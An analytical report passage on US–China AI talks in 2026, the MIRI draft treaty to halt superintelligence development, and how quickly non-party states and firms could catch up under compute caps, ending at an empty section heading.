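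In *The Nuclear Non-Protestation Treaty*, Watkins traces the Non-Proliferation Treaty to a temporary overlap of superpower interests. She argues that nuclear disarmament, once the cause of a peace movement, has become the main justification for threats and acts of war. The collusion argument, that the superpowers acted for themselves and at the expense of others, supports her account of the treaty's origins. Francis Gavin doubts that either power took its promises on civil technology and disarmament very seriously.

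Defenders can answer that the Non-Proliferation Treaty also serves states without the bomb. A country that renounces nuclear weapons gains a good deal if its neighbours do the same, and Ireland was asking for such an agreement before the superpowers were. Most members have stayed for more than fifty years, which is some evidence that they find the treaty worthwhile, but that evidence is weakened because leaving has serious consequences and some states consented under pressure. In H-Diplo/RJISSF's *Roundtable 15-35* (2024), a reviewer says that a book on American leadership of the regime plays down American coercion, especially at the conference that made the treaty permanent.

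These replies make a stronger case for most states' restraint than for the nuclear powers' privileges. A non-nuclear state can benefit from its neighbours' restraint and still fairly complain that the nuclear powers have not disarmed. The complaint also matters in practice, because enforcement is feasible only while most states comply willingly. The scholars Tom Sauer and Joelien Pretorius have asked when members might legitimately leave the NPT to force progress on disarmament. If a large group left, the remaining powers could not coerce them all, and threatening them would strengthen the case for leaving.

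Unequal terms have not always driven states out of treaties. Japan left the naval treaties over a ratio that still allowed it the world's third-largest fleet, yet Japan and Germany have stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows them no nuclear weapons. Both rely on American protection, which Japan did not have in 1936. If two powers ask other states to forgo a capability, offering them protection or a share of the benefits in return will make the agreement easier to justify and probably easier to enforce.

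## What US–China AI understandings and draft treaties say about other states and firms

The United States and China held three summits between May and November 2026 and discussed AI at all of them. Neither government has promised the other to cap the capability of its AI systems or the computing power used to train them, so there is no binding limit yet for a third country to undermine. They have agreed to hold talks, to warn each other of serious incidents and to keep humans involved in some military decisions. Proposals for a binding limit come from researchers, and the most detailed one would need help from several governments besides the United States and China.

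### The understandings of 2024 to 2026

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) explain in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that this was not a formal agreement. The two governments negotiated the timing and setting of the announcement, but each had its own reasons for the policy and did not make its restraint depend on the other's. A non-party can do little to undermine such a promise. Even if Russia let AI decide when to launch its missiles, the United States would still have good reason to keep humans in control of its own.

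The Beijing summit in May 2026 came a month after Anthropic, an American AI company, announced that its Claude Mythos model had found previously unknown security flaws in software. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep "non-state actors" from getting hold of such models. China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Bessent also said he did not think there would be any talks if China were ahead in the technology (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*).

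In September Bessent proposed an incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York. The talks did not cover American export controls on AI chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Xi then visited Washington, and the two governments announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for communicating about incidents. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI, and here it does not refer to machines far smarter than people. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) presents both governments' versions of the announcement, and the Chinese State Council's version uses "AI" throughout.

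Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which events would be serious enough for the channel or what each government would tell the other. The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), though it also led to plans for a memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries.

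The latest understanding dates from the Shenzhen summit in November. Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". He then said, more narrowly, that no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A drone that chose its own target in a skirmish would break the broad version but perhaps not the narrow one. Udinmwen pointed out that neither government had explained how the understanding would work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

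Third states could put more pressure on this promise than on the nuclear one. If another country's autonomous weapons reacted faster than weapons under human supervision, American and Chinese officers might see supervision as a handicap. But the understanding restricts how armed forces use AI, and both countries remain free to build whatever they like.

A limit on AI development does not seem close. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In a speech on 10 November Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover ways of testing advanced models before release. According to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), the dialogue carries no commitment to slow AI development.

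### What the talks say about outsiders

The "non-state actors" in Bessent's May remark are criminals and terrorists who might misuse a model someone else built. The 2026 announcements do not address the separate problem of a company developing frontier models in a third country. The published sentences on the dialogue and the incident channel don't mention third countries either.

Even the narrower aim conflicts with the open-weight models that both governments encourage. MacCarthy and Schonander write that almost all of China's models are open, while the Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 praised open models for their "geostrategic value". Anyone can download an open-weight model, and its developer cannot take it back, so a protocol could keep dangerous users away only from models that companies run on their own computers. MacCarthy and Schonander want the two countries to work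 together to make open models safer, but advise Washington not to press China to restrict them, since Beijing would see this as an attempt to hold back its AI industry.

Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection of essays by American and Chinese scholars who meet in an unofficial dialogue, covers the problem in more detail. Kyle Chan proposes that the two countries adopt common rules on what help their models may give users with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. Otherwise, a malicious user can choose whichever country's model has the weakest restrictions, which Chan calls "safety arbitrage". The same user could turn to a third country's model once one is good enough, so common rules would work only while the United States and China are well ahead of everyone else.

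Qi Haotian, a Chinese contributor, argues that commitments between governments are not enough, because companies, researchers and individual developers all handle the technology. Qi also warns that broad restrictions could widen the gap between rich and poor countries. Michael O'Hanlon, an American contributor, supports Chan's ideas but doubts they will be enough unless the major powers act with a shared purpose.

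Other governments may distrust any deal that the United States and China reach alone. Liu, in *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing*, writes that the May summit gave the rest of the world reason to worry about "a bilateral bargain over their heads". Bessent's description of the talks probably did not reassure them, since he spoke of writing American best practices and values into the rules and then rolling them out to the world. The two powers will find it harder to get help enforcing a limit on AI from governments that had no part in writing it.

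### The draft agreement from MIRI

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) provide the fullest text of a binding deal in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. They define artificial superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They believe that building it with anything like current methods could lead to human extinction, and they want to halt progress towards it until it can be made safe, which could take decades.

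This belief determines how the draft treats outsiders, because if a single project anywhere could kill everyone, even the smallest non-party matters. American planners reasoned similarly before the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, arguing that a single North Korean missile could justify a defence. Readers who think the danger is smaller may still find parts of the draft useful but will probably reject its harsher measures.

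Scher and colleagues want every country to join their proposed agreement, but they would give the United States and China control of it. The two powers would form an Executive Council, which would act only by consensus and could add members. A technical body would run the agreement day to day, and either power could veto its decisions. Other parties could recommend amendments but not vote on them. A country such as India would thus accept rules that Washington and Beijing could later change without its consent. This inequality could cause as much resentment as the privileges of the nuclear powers have.

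The draft limits training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic calculations. It also limits how many chips anyone may hold without supervision, using Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, as the unit.

| Limit | Level | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Strict Threshold | 10²⁴ FLOP | No one may train a new model with more than this |
| Strict Post-training Threshold | 10²³ FLOP | No one may train an older model further with more than this |
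| Monitored Threshold | 10²² FLOP | Larger training runs need approval and supervision |
| Chip cluster | 16 H100-equivalents | Larger clusters must be in declared, monitored facilities |

Developers were already exceeding the top limit in 2025. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times what the draft would allow, and 50 to 100 existing models had passed the limit by the middle of that year. People could go on using those models because many were already available to download. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to reach the monitored level and two years to reach the top limit. At that speed, a training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's would take six years.

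Scher and colleagues call these numbers their best guesses and would let the parties revise them. A more serious problem is that they designed the controls mainly for training. In August 2025 they thought that running existing models did not obviously do much to advance AI, but that view looks weaker now that models do part of the research at leading companies. They acknowledge that an agreement reached once models do such research would also have to control how people use finished models, which would be more intrusive.

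Their plan has stages, and the 2026 understandings match some of the early ones. The 2024 nuclear statement is a starting point, and secure channels between officials are part of the second stage. In that stage, the two governments would also disclose their most consequential systems to each other every year and give notice of large training runs, but they have agreed to neither. The plan introduces limits only in the third stage.

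### Stopping research as well as training

A cap on training compute becomes less effective as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third every year. At that rate, a result that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and a cluster small enough to escape supervision could produce it in a week. Progress can also be sudden. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone reduced the compute needed by about as much as two years of typical progress.

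The draft would therefore ban or supervise research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, and research into better AI chips. Work on particular uses, such as drug discovery or self-driving cars, could continue. The parties would also have to stop people under their jurisdiction from funding, teaching or otherwise helping banned research anywhere. This is the draft's main measure against companies moving abroad. A laboratory in a non-party state could still operate, but it would have trouble recruiting staff or raising money in the United States and China.

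This provision depends on a fairly small number of people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. In a separate article on states that stay out, the MIRI Technical Governance Team warns that even a few researchers who moved to a non-party could help it disproportionately. The team suggests paying former AI developers to do safer work and arresting those who go abroad to evade the ban.

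A research ban is hard to enforce because research is much easier to hide than a data centre. A few people with ordinary computers might develop an entirely different approach to AI, and Scher and colleagues concede that intelligence agencies could miss them. They answer that most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs, so a ban would slow the field a great deal even if some people broke it. That is plausible inside the coalition, but less plausible where a non-party government openly employs researchers and honours them for their work. The draft relies mainly on denying such a government chips.

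### Chips and the states that make them

Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each party would have to find every cluster in its territory above the limit and place it in declared facilities. Owners could keep their chips and use them for permitted work. Inspectors, sales records, intelligence and whistleblowers would together give each government some confidence that the other had complied. Parties could normally buy AI chips from one another, but would normally have to refuse to sell chips or chipmaking machines to non-parties.

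A non-party would then have to train frontier models with the chips it already had. Chips wear out and become obsolete within a few years, so its position should worsen. The draft would still let non-parties rent computing power inside the coalition, because inspectors could see how they used it, though the parties could ban this too.

The United States and China could not enforce these chip controls by themselves. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, with Micron in the United States, dominate the market for the high-speed memory that AI chips need. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea would all have to cooperate, and any of them could open a large gap in the controls by refusing. The United States and the Soviet Union needed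 much less help from third countries to uphold their Cold War missile treaties, though controls on nuclear exports required other suppliers to join.

These governments would have reasons to hesitate. Every sale of chipmaking equipment, even to another party, would need the Executive Council's consensus, so Beijing could block a Dutch sale to Japan and Washington could block one to China. The council might also cap annual world production of AI chips. In return, the suppliers would keep a legal market, and Scher and colleagues expect that states with special leverage over AI might get seats on the council. A seat with a veto would strongly encourage them to join, but each new veto would slow decisions.

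Taiwan is the hardest case, because China claims it and would object to its signing as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest following the nuclear precedent. Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it says it is bound by the treaty's principles, and it accepts international inspections under an arrangement that includes the United States. A similar arrangement for chips might work in principle, but Taiwan would be giving inspectors who answer partly to Beijing access to its most valuable industry, and it would want something substantial from Washington in exchange.

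The main argument against denying chips to a country is that it encourages the country to make its own. China's behaviour supports this. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few of the Nvidia chips they could still buy, because China was trying to build its own supply. But he also thought China was probably many years behind. If a country with China's money and engineers needs that long, most others would need longer. The MIRI team considers it virtually impossible for an outsider to make leading chips if China, the United States and their close allies all refuse to help. But an outsider might not need the best chips if better methods let it do more with ordinary ones.

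The draft would normally allow chip sales to China, which would have to be a party, but the US government now uses chip controls against China. It tightened them again on 16 November, including for overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Some American experts who favour AI safety talks, including the former Biden administration official Chris McGuire, want to keep export controls out of the talks altogether. The talks can avoid the subject while they cover only testing and incidents, but an agreement of this kind would have to deal with it.

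### Benefits for states that join

Supporters of the draft would rather recruit non-parties than punish them. Under its terms, only parties may own large AI clusters or chip factories, so joining would let a country keep using AI at scale without fear of a hostile response. The MIRI team also proposes access to the coalition's computers for beneficial projects, technical help for poorer countries, and help with the cost of monitoring. The United States and China, as the first members of the council, would pay for the regular budget. Their companies would have to set aside capacity for foreign users, probably at a subsidised price.

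This looks like a good offer for a country with no realistic chance of building frontier AI, because it gains access to computers it could not afford and gives up only development it was unlikely to achieve. But a country close to the frontier could expect large profits from staying out and selling a better model than anyone in the coalition may legally train, and its companies would lobby against joining. The MIRI team acknowledges this and warns that reluctance could spread as firms in countries that were ready to join began to fear the competition.

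Under the draft, the coalition could ban imports of AI services from non-parties, which would leave companies outside it with few rich customers. This might work well against a firm that sells access to a model over the internet, especially if it needs American or Chinese buyers. It would do little against an open-weight model, because users could download it without paying anyone. Benefits and import bans therefore work best against companies that want to make money. A government that wants AI for its armed forces or security would need a different inducement, such as protection by one of the two powers, which the draft mentions only briefly.

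### Sanctions on states that stay out

If a country stayed outside the coalition and began to approach the limits, the coalition could move on to trade sanctions, visa bans and restrictions on assets. These measures hurt most when all of a country's main trading partners take part. One advantage of having two rivals, the United States and China, lead the coalition together is that a sanctioned state would lose its two most obvious alternative partners.

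The standard objection is that North Korea kept its nuclear programme despite severe sanctions, and Scher's team at MIRI concedes that the punishment was not enough. But training frontier AI takes thousands of specialised chips, and the team argues that most countries with many of these chips depend heavily on trade with the United States, China or both. That makes them more vulnerable to sanctions than North Korea was.

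The countries best placed to continue without the two powers are also more valuable as friends. Several are American allies, so Washington would have to join Beijing in threatening France or Japan. Washington put that kind of pressure on South Korea over nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but it later made an exception for Pakistan, and China might make one for Russia. If each power protected its own friends, the sanctions would fall mainly on countries that neither cared about.

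### Limits that tighten

The draft lets the head of the technical body change the compute limits, the permitted cluster size or the boundaries of banned research at once if waiting would be dangerous. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. AI can change much faster than a fleet of battleships, and the draft lets an official act more quickly than any earlier treaty in this history did.

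Scher and colleagues would tighten limits on training runs as new methods made smaller runs dangerous, even if those methods came from a non-party. The escalator clauses of the 1930s instead loosened limits in response to an outsider. Scher and colleagues do not want the parties to match an outsider's progress, because they think everyone loses if anyone succeeds. The lower limits would stop people inside the coalition from copying the non-party's methods and lead the coalition to treat smaller foreign projects as threats, but they would not bind the non-party.

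Each improvement made outside the agreement would force the parties to give up more of their own permitted AI work, while the non-party kept the benefits. The limits might eventually have to cover ordinary home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider undesirable and possibly unenforceable. They argue that the research ban should slow the process enough to avoid this, but accept that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. An escalator clause would give the parties a legal option short of abandoning the agreement.

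A deadlock is also possible, because either country can stop a reduction from lasting beyond thirty days, and the one whose companies had more to lose would be tempted to do so. The emergency power is useful because it gives them a month to negotiate, but it cannot replace agreement between them.

### Force as a last resort

The draft's harshest article authorises "Protective Actions" against any state or other actor that appears to be working towards superintelligence, whether or not it has joined the treaty. These actions include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. A government should normally try sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council first. If it does act, it must explain its action publicly, minimise harm to civilians and stop once the threat is over, and it may not use the action to take territory or overthrow a government. Other parties promise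 not to retaliate.

A non-party would hold back because it would expect to be stopped before it finished. At a minimum, the United States and China would each have to stand aside while the other acted against it. Scher and colleagues cite precedents including the American and Israeli attacks on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in 1998.

The legal objection is that two countries cannot sign away a third country's protection from attack. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter and argue that this right may have to cover action taken before a superintelligence exists. Many governments would dispute such an early use of force. The practical objection is stronger, because some possible non-parties have nuclear weapons, and bombing a data centre in Russia or France could start the kind of war the agreement is meant to help prevent.

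Scher and colleagues reply that a clear threat should make attacks rare, and that even a dangerous strike is better than extinction. The second argument works only for governments that share their view of superintelligence, and they acknowledge that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in mid-2025 to accept a halt. In 1963, Kennedy could not persuade Khrushchev to act with him even against a more familiar danger, China's first bomb.

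The article also lets a single party judge the evidence and attack before the Executive Council reviews its action. The council decides by consensus, so the United States and China could each presumably block a finding against its own strike. A small state might reasonably fear that either power would use the article against an inconvenient neighbour. Special inspections of suspicious sites also require consensus, so either power could refuse one on its own territory, although both could still rely on their own intelligence agencies.

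### Leaving the agreement

The draft keeps the usual clause allowing a party to withdraw because of extraordinary events, and a non-party's progress in AI could easily count as one. The notice period is twelve months, longer than under the INF Treaty or New START.

Unlike those treaties, the draft would require a state to give up its large clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment, or make them permanently unusable, before leaving. This is meant to stop a country from joining, buying chips as a member and then racing ahead after it leaves. The coalition could probably enforce this condition against a small country that relies on imports.

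It is hard to see who would enforce the removal of chips from the United States or China if either left the treaty. A departing superpower would have good reason to keep its chips, and it would hold a veto on the council supervising their removal. Scher and colleagues suggest stronger safeguards that are not in the draft but that negotiators could add, such as chips that stop working unless several parties keep renewing their licences, or data centres located in third countries, which could seize them if a party left. Hosting data centres would give some smaller states an important role, but would also make them targets in any dispute between the two powers.

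### Other designs

Some proposals include no cap, and others would start with different countries. The table compares how four of these proposals would treat the two powers and everyone else.

| Design | What would restrain the United States and China | What would restrain others |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel exchange of safety practices | Each government's own judgement | Nothing directly |
| Deterrence by sabotage | Fear of attack by a rival | The same fear, and controls on chips and models |
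| Joint development project | A share in one common project | The wish for access to its results |
| Coalition begun by middle powers | Loss of supplies or markets | Their own promises |

MacCarthy and Schonander favour the most modest design. Officials and technical experts from the two countries would regularly share what they had learned about testing models and making them safer, and neither country would have to make concessions. They reject McGuire's suggestion that the talks should aim for some constraints on both countries' AI. They also think it is too early for the analyst Paul Triolo's plan, in which the two governments would agree on red lines for issues such as model theft and the use of AI by third parties.

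Under the parallel approach, neither country restrains itself in exchange for restraint by the other, so an outsider's growth would not spoil a bargain. The approach would not hold the outsider back either, except by giving it better safety methods to copy. MacCarthy and Schonander hope the talks could grow into a wider network of regulators. An international network of AI safety institutes has existed since 2024, but China is not a member. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep two more ambitious ideas separate: a Chinese proposal for a world AI cooperation organisation, and a US-led coalition to shape AI rules that was raised at the 2026 G7 summit. If both went ahead, countries might end up choosing between two sets of rules, and the gaps between them would be harder to close.

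Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed deterrence by sabotage in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect that if one state made an aggressive bid for sole control of advanced AI, its rivals would disable the project, first covertly and then, if necessary, by attacking its data centres. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They also propose keeping chips and powerful models away from terrorists and rogue states.

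Such a threat does not depend on anyone signing a treaty, so the distinction between parties and non-parties largely disappears. A third country that came close to the frontier would face the same danger as China or the United States. But each additional country near the frontier would also add to the risk that a government misreads a rival's project and attacks it. Critics can object that a state might not recognise a dangerous project in time, and that the line between ordinary progress and a bid for dominance is vague. Supporters can answer that very large data centres are hard to hide and that governments could make their red lines clearer. That answer will get weaker if better methods let smaller data centres do the same work. The MIRI draft uses much the same threat but adds an agreed limit, so governments at least know what they must not do.

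Other researchers have suggested that governments build advanced AI together in one global project. States outside it would have an incentive to join if it produced better systems than they could make. Scher and colleagues object that no one yet knows how to make such systems safe, and that an international team would face the same problem as a company. However, they include a cautious project under global monitoring among their possible conditions for ending the halt.

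Middle powers could also begin an agreement without waiting for the United States and China. They would give up little by promising not to build superintelligence, because few of them are near the frontier of AI development. Their influence would come from the supply chain. If the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan acted together, they could slow AI development in both superpowers by withholding chips, memory and chipmaking machines. A larger group could restrict access to its markets.

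However, all three depend on trade with the two superpowers, and South Korea and Taiwan also depend on the United States for protection. Washington could probably break such a coalition by threatening one member at a time. It may be more realistic for these states to agree on their terms beforehand, so that if the United States and China negotiate a limit that depends on their factories, they can ask for a vote on how it works.

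## How fast other states and firms could catch up with a capped US–China frontier

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, supports talking to China about AI but opposes any binding limit. In *AI Dialogue with China*, written a week before a Trump–Xi summit, it warns that if the United States restrains its own firms, "other nations can leverage that to catch up to or surpass U.S. capabilities." The paper's historical examples are mostly about treaty partners, such as Japan, which left the naval treaties, and the Soviet Union, which secretly built biological weapons after signing the 1972 convention against them. A US–China limit would bind the United States' closest competitor, so unless China cheated or left, the nations to worry about would be those that never signed.

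Scher and colleagues, who want such a limit, accept that outsiders would catch up if nobody stopped them. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the limit elsewhere, the next developer would take "a couple of years". China's participation would therefore add roughly eighteen months. They based this estimate on a 2025 ranking of existing models, and it depends on how many chips outsiders can get and how fast training methods improve.

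### What changes when the leaders stop

At present a follower can improve quickly for years without catching up, because the leaders improve too. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Suppose a follower has 1% of the leader's training compute and both grow their compute fivefold a year, while better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third of the previous year's level. The follower then stays 1.7 years behind for as long as both continue. If the leader stops, the follower catches up after 1.7 years and can keep improving.

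This assumes that the leader's capability stops improving. A treaty might cap the size of training runs but not restrict research, and the parties' models would then keep improving without larger runs. A follower using the same methods could close the gap only by adding chips. If it started with 1% of the permitted compute and doubled its compute every year, it would need 6.6 years to catch up. With a fixed stock of chips, it would never catch up. A cap on compute alone would erode more slowly than a full halt, but it would also do less to stop the parties from building something dangerous.

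### Who is outside, and what they have

About 72% of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch, a research group, based these figures on customs records and estimates of China's own production. The American share of new computing power rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China's share is about 18% by number of chips, but many of its chips are weaker models.

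That leaves about 18% of computing power for the rest of the world. The world total was around 20 million H100-equivalents in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), so the rest of the world may have about 3.6 million. This computing power is spread over many countries and is mostly used for ordinary commercial work, with very little used to build leading models. The writer Dror Poleg charted Epoch's data to August 2026 and found that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train frontier models.

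The best-known companies elsewhere that train large general-purpose models are Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada. Many governments also want models or data centres of their own:

- The European Commission proposed in 2025 to support up to five "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips.
- The United Arab Emirates agreed with the United States in 2025 on a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI and Oracle were to operate its first large data centre.
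- Nvidia said in October 2025 that it would supply more than 260,000 chips to South Korea's government and companies.
- Japan has subsidised model developers, including Preferred Networks, since 2024.
- India offers start-ups such as Sarvam cheap access to a shared pool, which had about 38,000 chips in late 2025.

Most of these figures are plans, and a single American company has more. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. India's pool would be about 2% of that even if every chip in it matched an H100. One European gigafactory would be about 6%, or somewhat more with newer chips. South Korea's order is larger, but several companies and the government will share it.

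A small country can already train its own model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes how a public consortium in Switzerland trained a national model, Apertus, on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and code. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. By a common rule of thumb of six calculations per parameter per token, training took about 6 × 10²⁴ calculations (FLOP). This is about 1% of Epoch's rough estimate for Grok 4, an American model released in 2025.

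It is also six times the top limit in the MIRI draft. The draft would let the parties keep using their best existing models, so Switzerland would still be far behind. But a Swiss public consortium could legally repeat a training run that would be illegal for Google.

### Companies that a party can regulate

A company can have its headquarters in one country and its computers in another. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, compare the two for 47 countries and territories. Swiss-based firms hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, while activity on Swiss territory accounts for only one. Vietnam has one position through its firms and four through activity on its territory. Liu and Turobov note that neither a firm's headquarters nor its activity in a country is enough to establish government control.

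A US–China treaty could therefore reach some of the computing power outside the two countries. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71% of the world's AI computing power. The US government can regulate what these companies do abroad, and it could probably stop OpenAI from training a forbidden model in Abu Dhabi.

Neither Washington nor Beijing could order the French company Mistral to stop training, so Mistral would be outside the agreement unless France joined. But the United States could refuse Mistral new advanced chips, though it could not take back the ones Mistral already had. American export rules cover advanced chips made abroad with American technology, and the government kept the rules' worldwide scope when it revised them in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

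A treaty would also give companies a reason to move abroad. Computing costs would not stop them, because chips are the main expense and cost about the same everywhere. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin 2026), a World Bank study of 85 countries, finds that the cost of producing computing power differs by only 12–20% between countries. But it also finds that cheap electricity rarely makes a country a successful exporter of computing, because customers want stable regulation, reliable contracts and good political relations. A country that sheltered banned AI work would have trouble offering these to American or Chinese customers.

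Staff could move to a non-party more easily than computers could. But OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their computing power from large cloud companies and other providers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Researchers who left would lose access to most of it, and their new host would have to provide its own chips or seize a foreign company's data centre.

That might be enough for a single large training run. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 100,000 well-connected H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 12 days. But very large models run poorly on many older servers, which closely link only eight chips, while the newest link 72. Still, some outsiders may already be closer to having the hardware for a frontier training run than to having the people and experience to make it work.

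### How far behind followers are now

Anyone can already download models that are months behind the best. On 3 December 2026 the strongest open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China's Moonshot. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates that a closed model had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The strongest American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka adds that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, which would make the true lag longer.

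Other measures give similar or longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average lag at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, but at six to seven months for cyber skills in October 2026. Mozilla estimates a lag of 4.4 months from the length of tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models* finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune their models to public tests, deliberately or not, so the private results may reflect real ability better.

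Part of the difficulty is that tests date quickly. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every test reflects the period in which it was made, so it is a mistake to use one set to compare models from different years. A range of three to ten months is about as precise as the evidence allows.

These lags mostly describe American and Chinese companies, which a treaty would bind. Chinese models as a whole have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and by as much as fourteen, according to Epoch AI. Developers in other countries are generally further behind with models they train themselves, but they would keep every open-weight model released before the treaty took effect. An Indian or Emirati company could download the best Chinese open-weight model and train it further, which takes much less compute than training one from scratch.

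A firm that can run and adapt a model cannot necessarily build its successor. Open-weight developers usually publish the finished parameters without the full data and methods used to produce them. A firm that had only adapted other developers' models would have to learn how to train a larger one, and several expensive attempts might fail first.

### Training costs and better methods

A frontier training run costs less than many governments spend on a new warship. Scher and colleagues' figures imply that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take one H100 about 28 million hours. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that run would cost about $56 million, and one the size of Grok 4's about $280 million.

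The research behind the training run costs far more than the run itself. OpenAI used about half its computing power for research and training in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Renting that much for a year at the same price would cost about $15 billion. Developers use this computing power to test ideas, most of which fail, and to make smaller models before the final one. A follower that knows what worked can skip some of this, but a company looking for new methods cannot. Private companies outside the United States and China would struggle to raise that much year after year, though a rich government could.

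The other way to lower the cost is to need less compute. Researchers measure how quickly this need falls by looking for newer models that match an older one's ability with a smaller training run. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses this method to check its own estimates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found a two- to sixfold improvement each year. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a much wider range of published estimates, from threefold to sixtyfold. At the highest rate, a run that costs $56 million this year would cost under $1 million next year.

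### A formula for catch-up time

If the parties stop at a fixed capability, a non-party's catch-up time depends on three numbers:

**catch-up time in years = ln(1/f) / ln(r × g)**

Here f is the non-party's training compute as a share of what the parties used to reach their stopping point. Each year, better methods cut the compute needed for the same result by a factor of r, and the non-party's compute grows by a factor of g. After t years, the non-party has f × (r × g)^t of the compute it needs. It catches up when this share reaches 1, and solving for t gives the formula.

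Suppose f is 1%, as it roughly is for the Swiss model compared with Grok 4. If r is 3 and the non-party doubles its compute every year, it catches up in about 2.6 years. If it gets no more chips, so that g is 1, it takes 4.2 years. If methods also improve only 1.5-fold a year, it takes 11.4 years.

Published estimates can replace some of these round numbers, including g. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) estimates that the total stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If a non-party kept its share of the world's chips, its computing power would grow at about these rates. The table keeps f at 1% and shows catch-up time in years.

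| Yearly improvement in methods (r) | No new chips (g = 1) | g = 2.5 | g = 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 11.4 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| 2-fold | 6.6 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 6-fold | 2.6 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 60-fold | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The 1.5-fold row is an assumption about slower progress, while the other rows come from the published ranges. The times in the table would be half as long if f were 10%, and 50% longer if f were 0.1%.

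If non-parties can keep buying chips, most estimates of the catch-up time are between 1.5 and 3.5 years, close to Scher and colleagues' "couple of years". Denying them chips makes the most difference when methods improve slowly. It adds about eight years if r is 1.5, but only about one year if r is 6. A coalition that controlled chips but let research continue could lose much of this added delay.

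### How well the formula fits past followers

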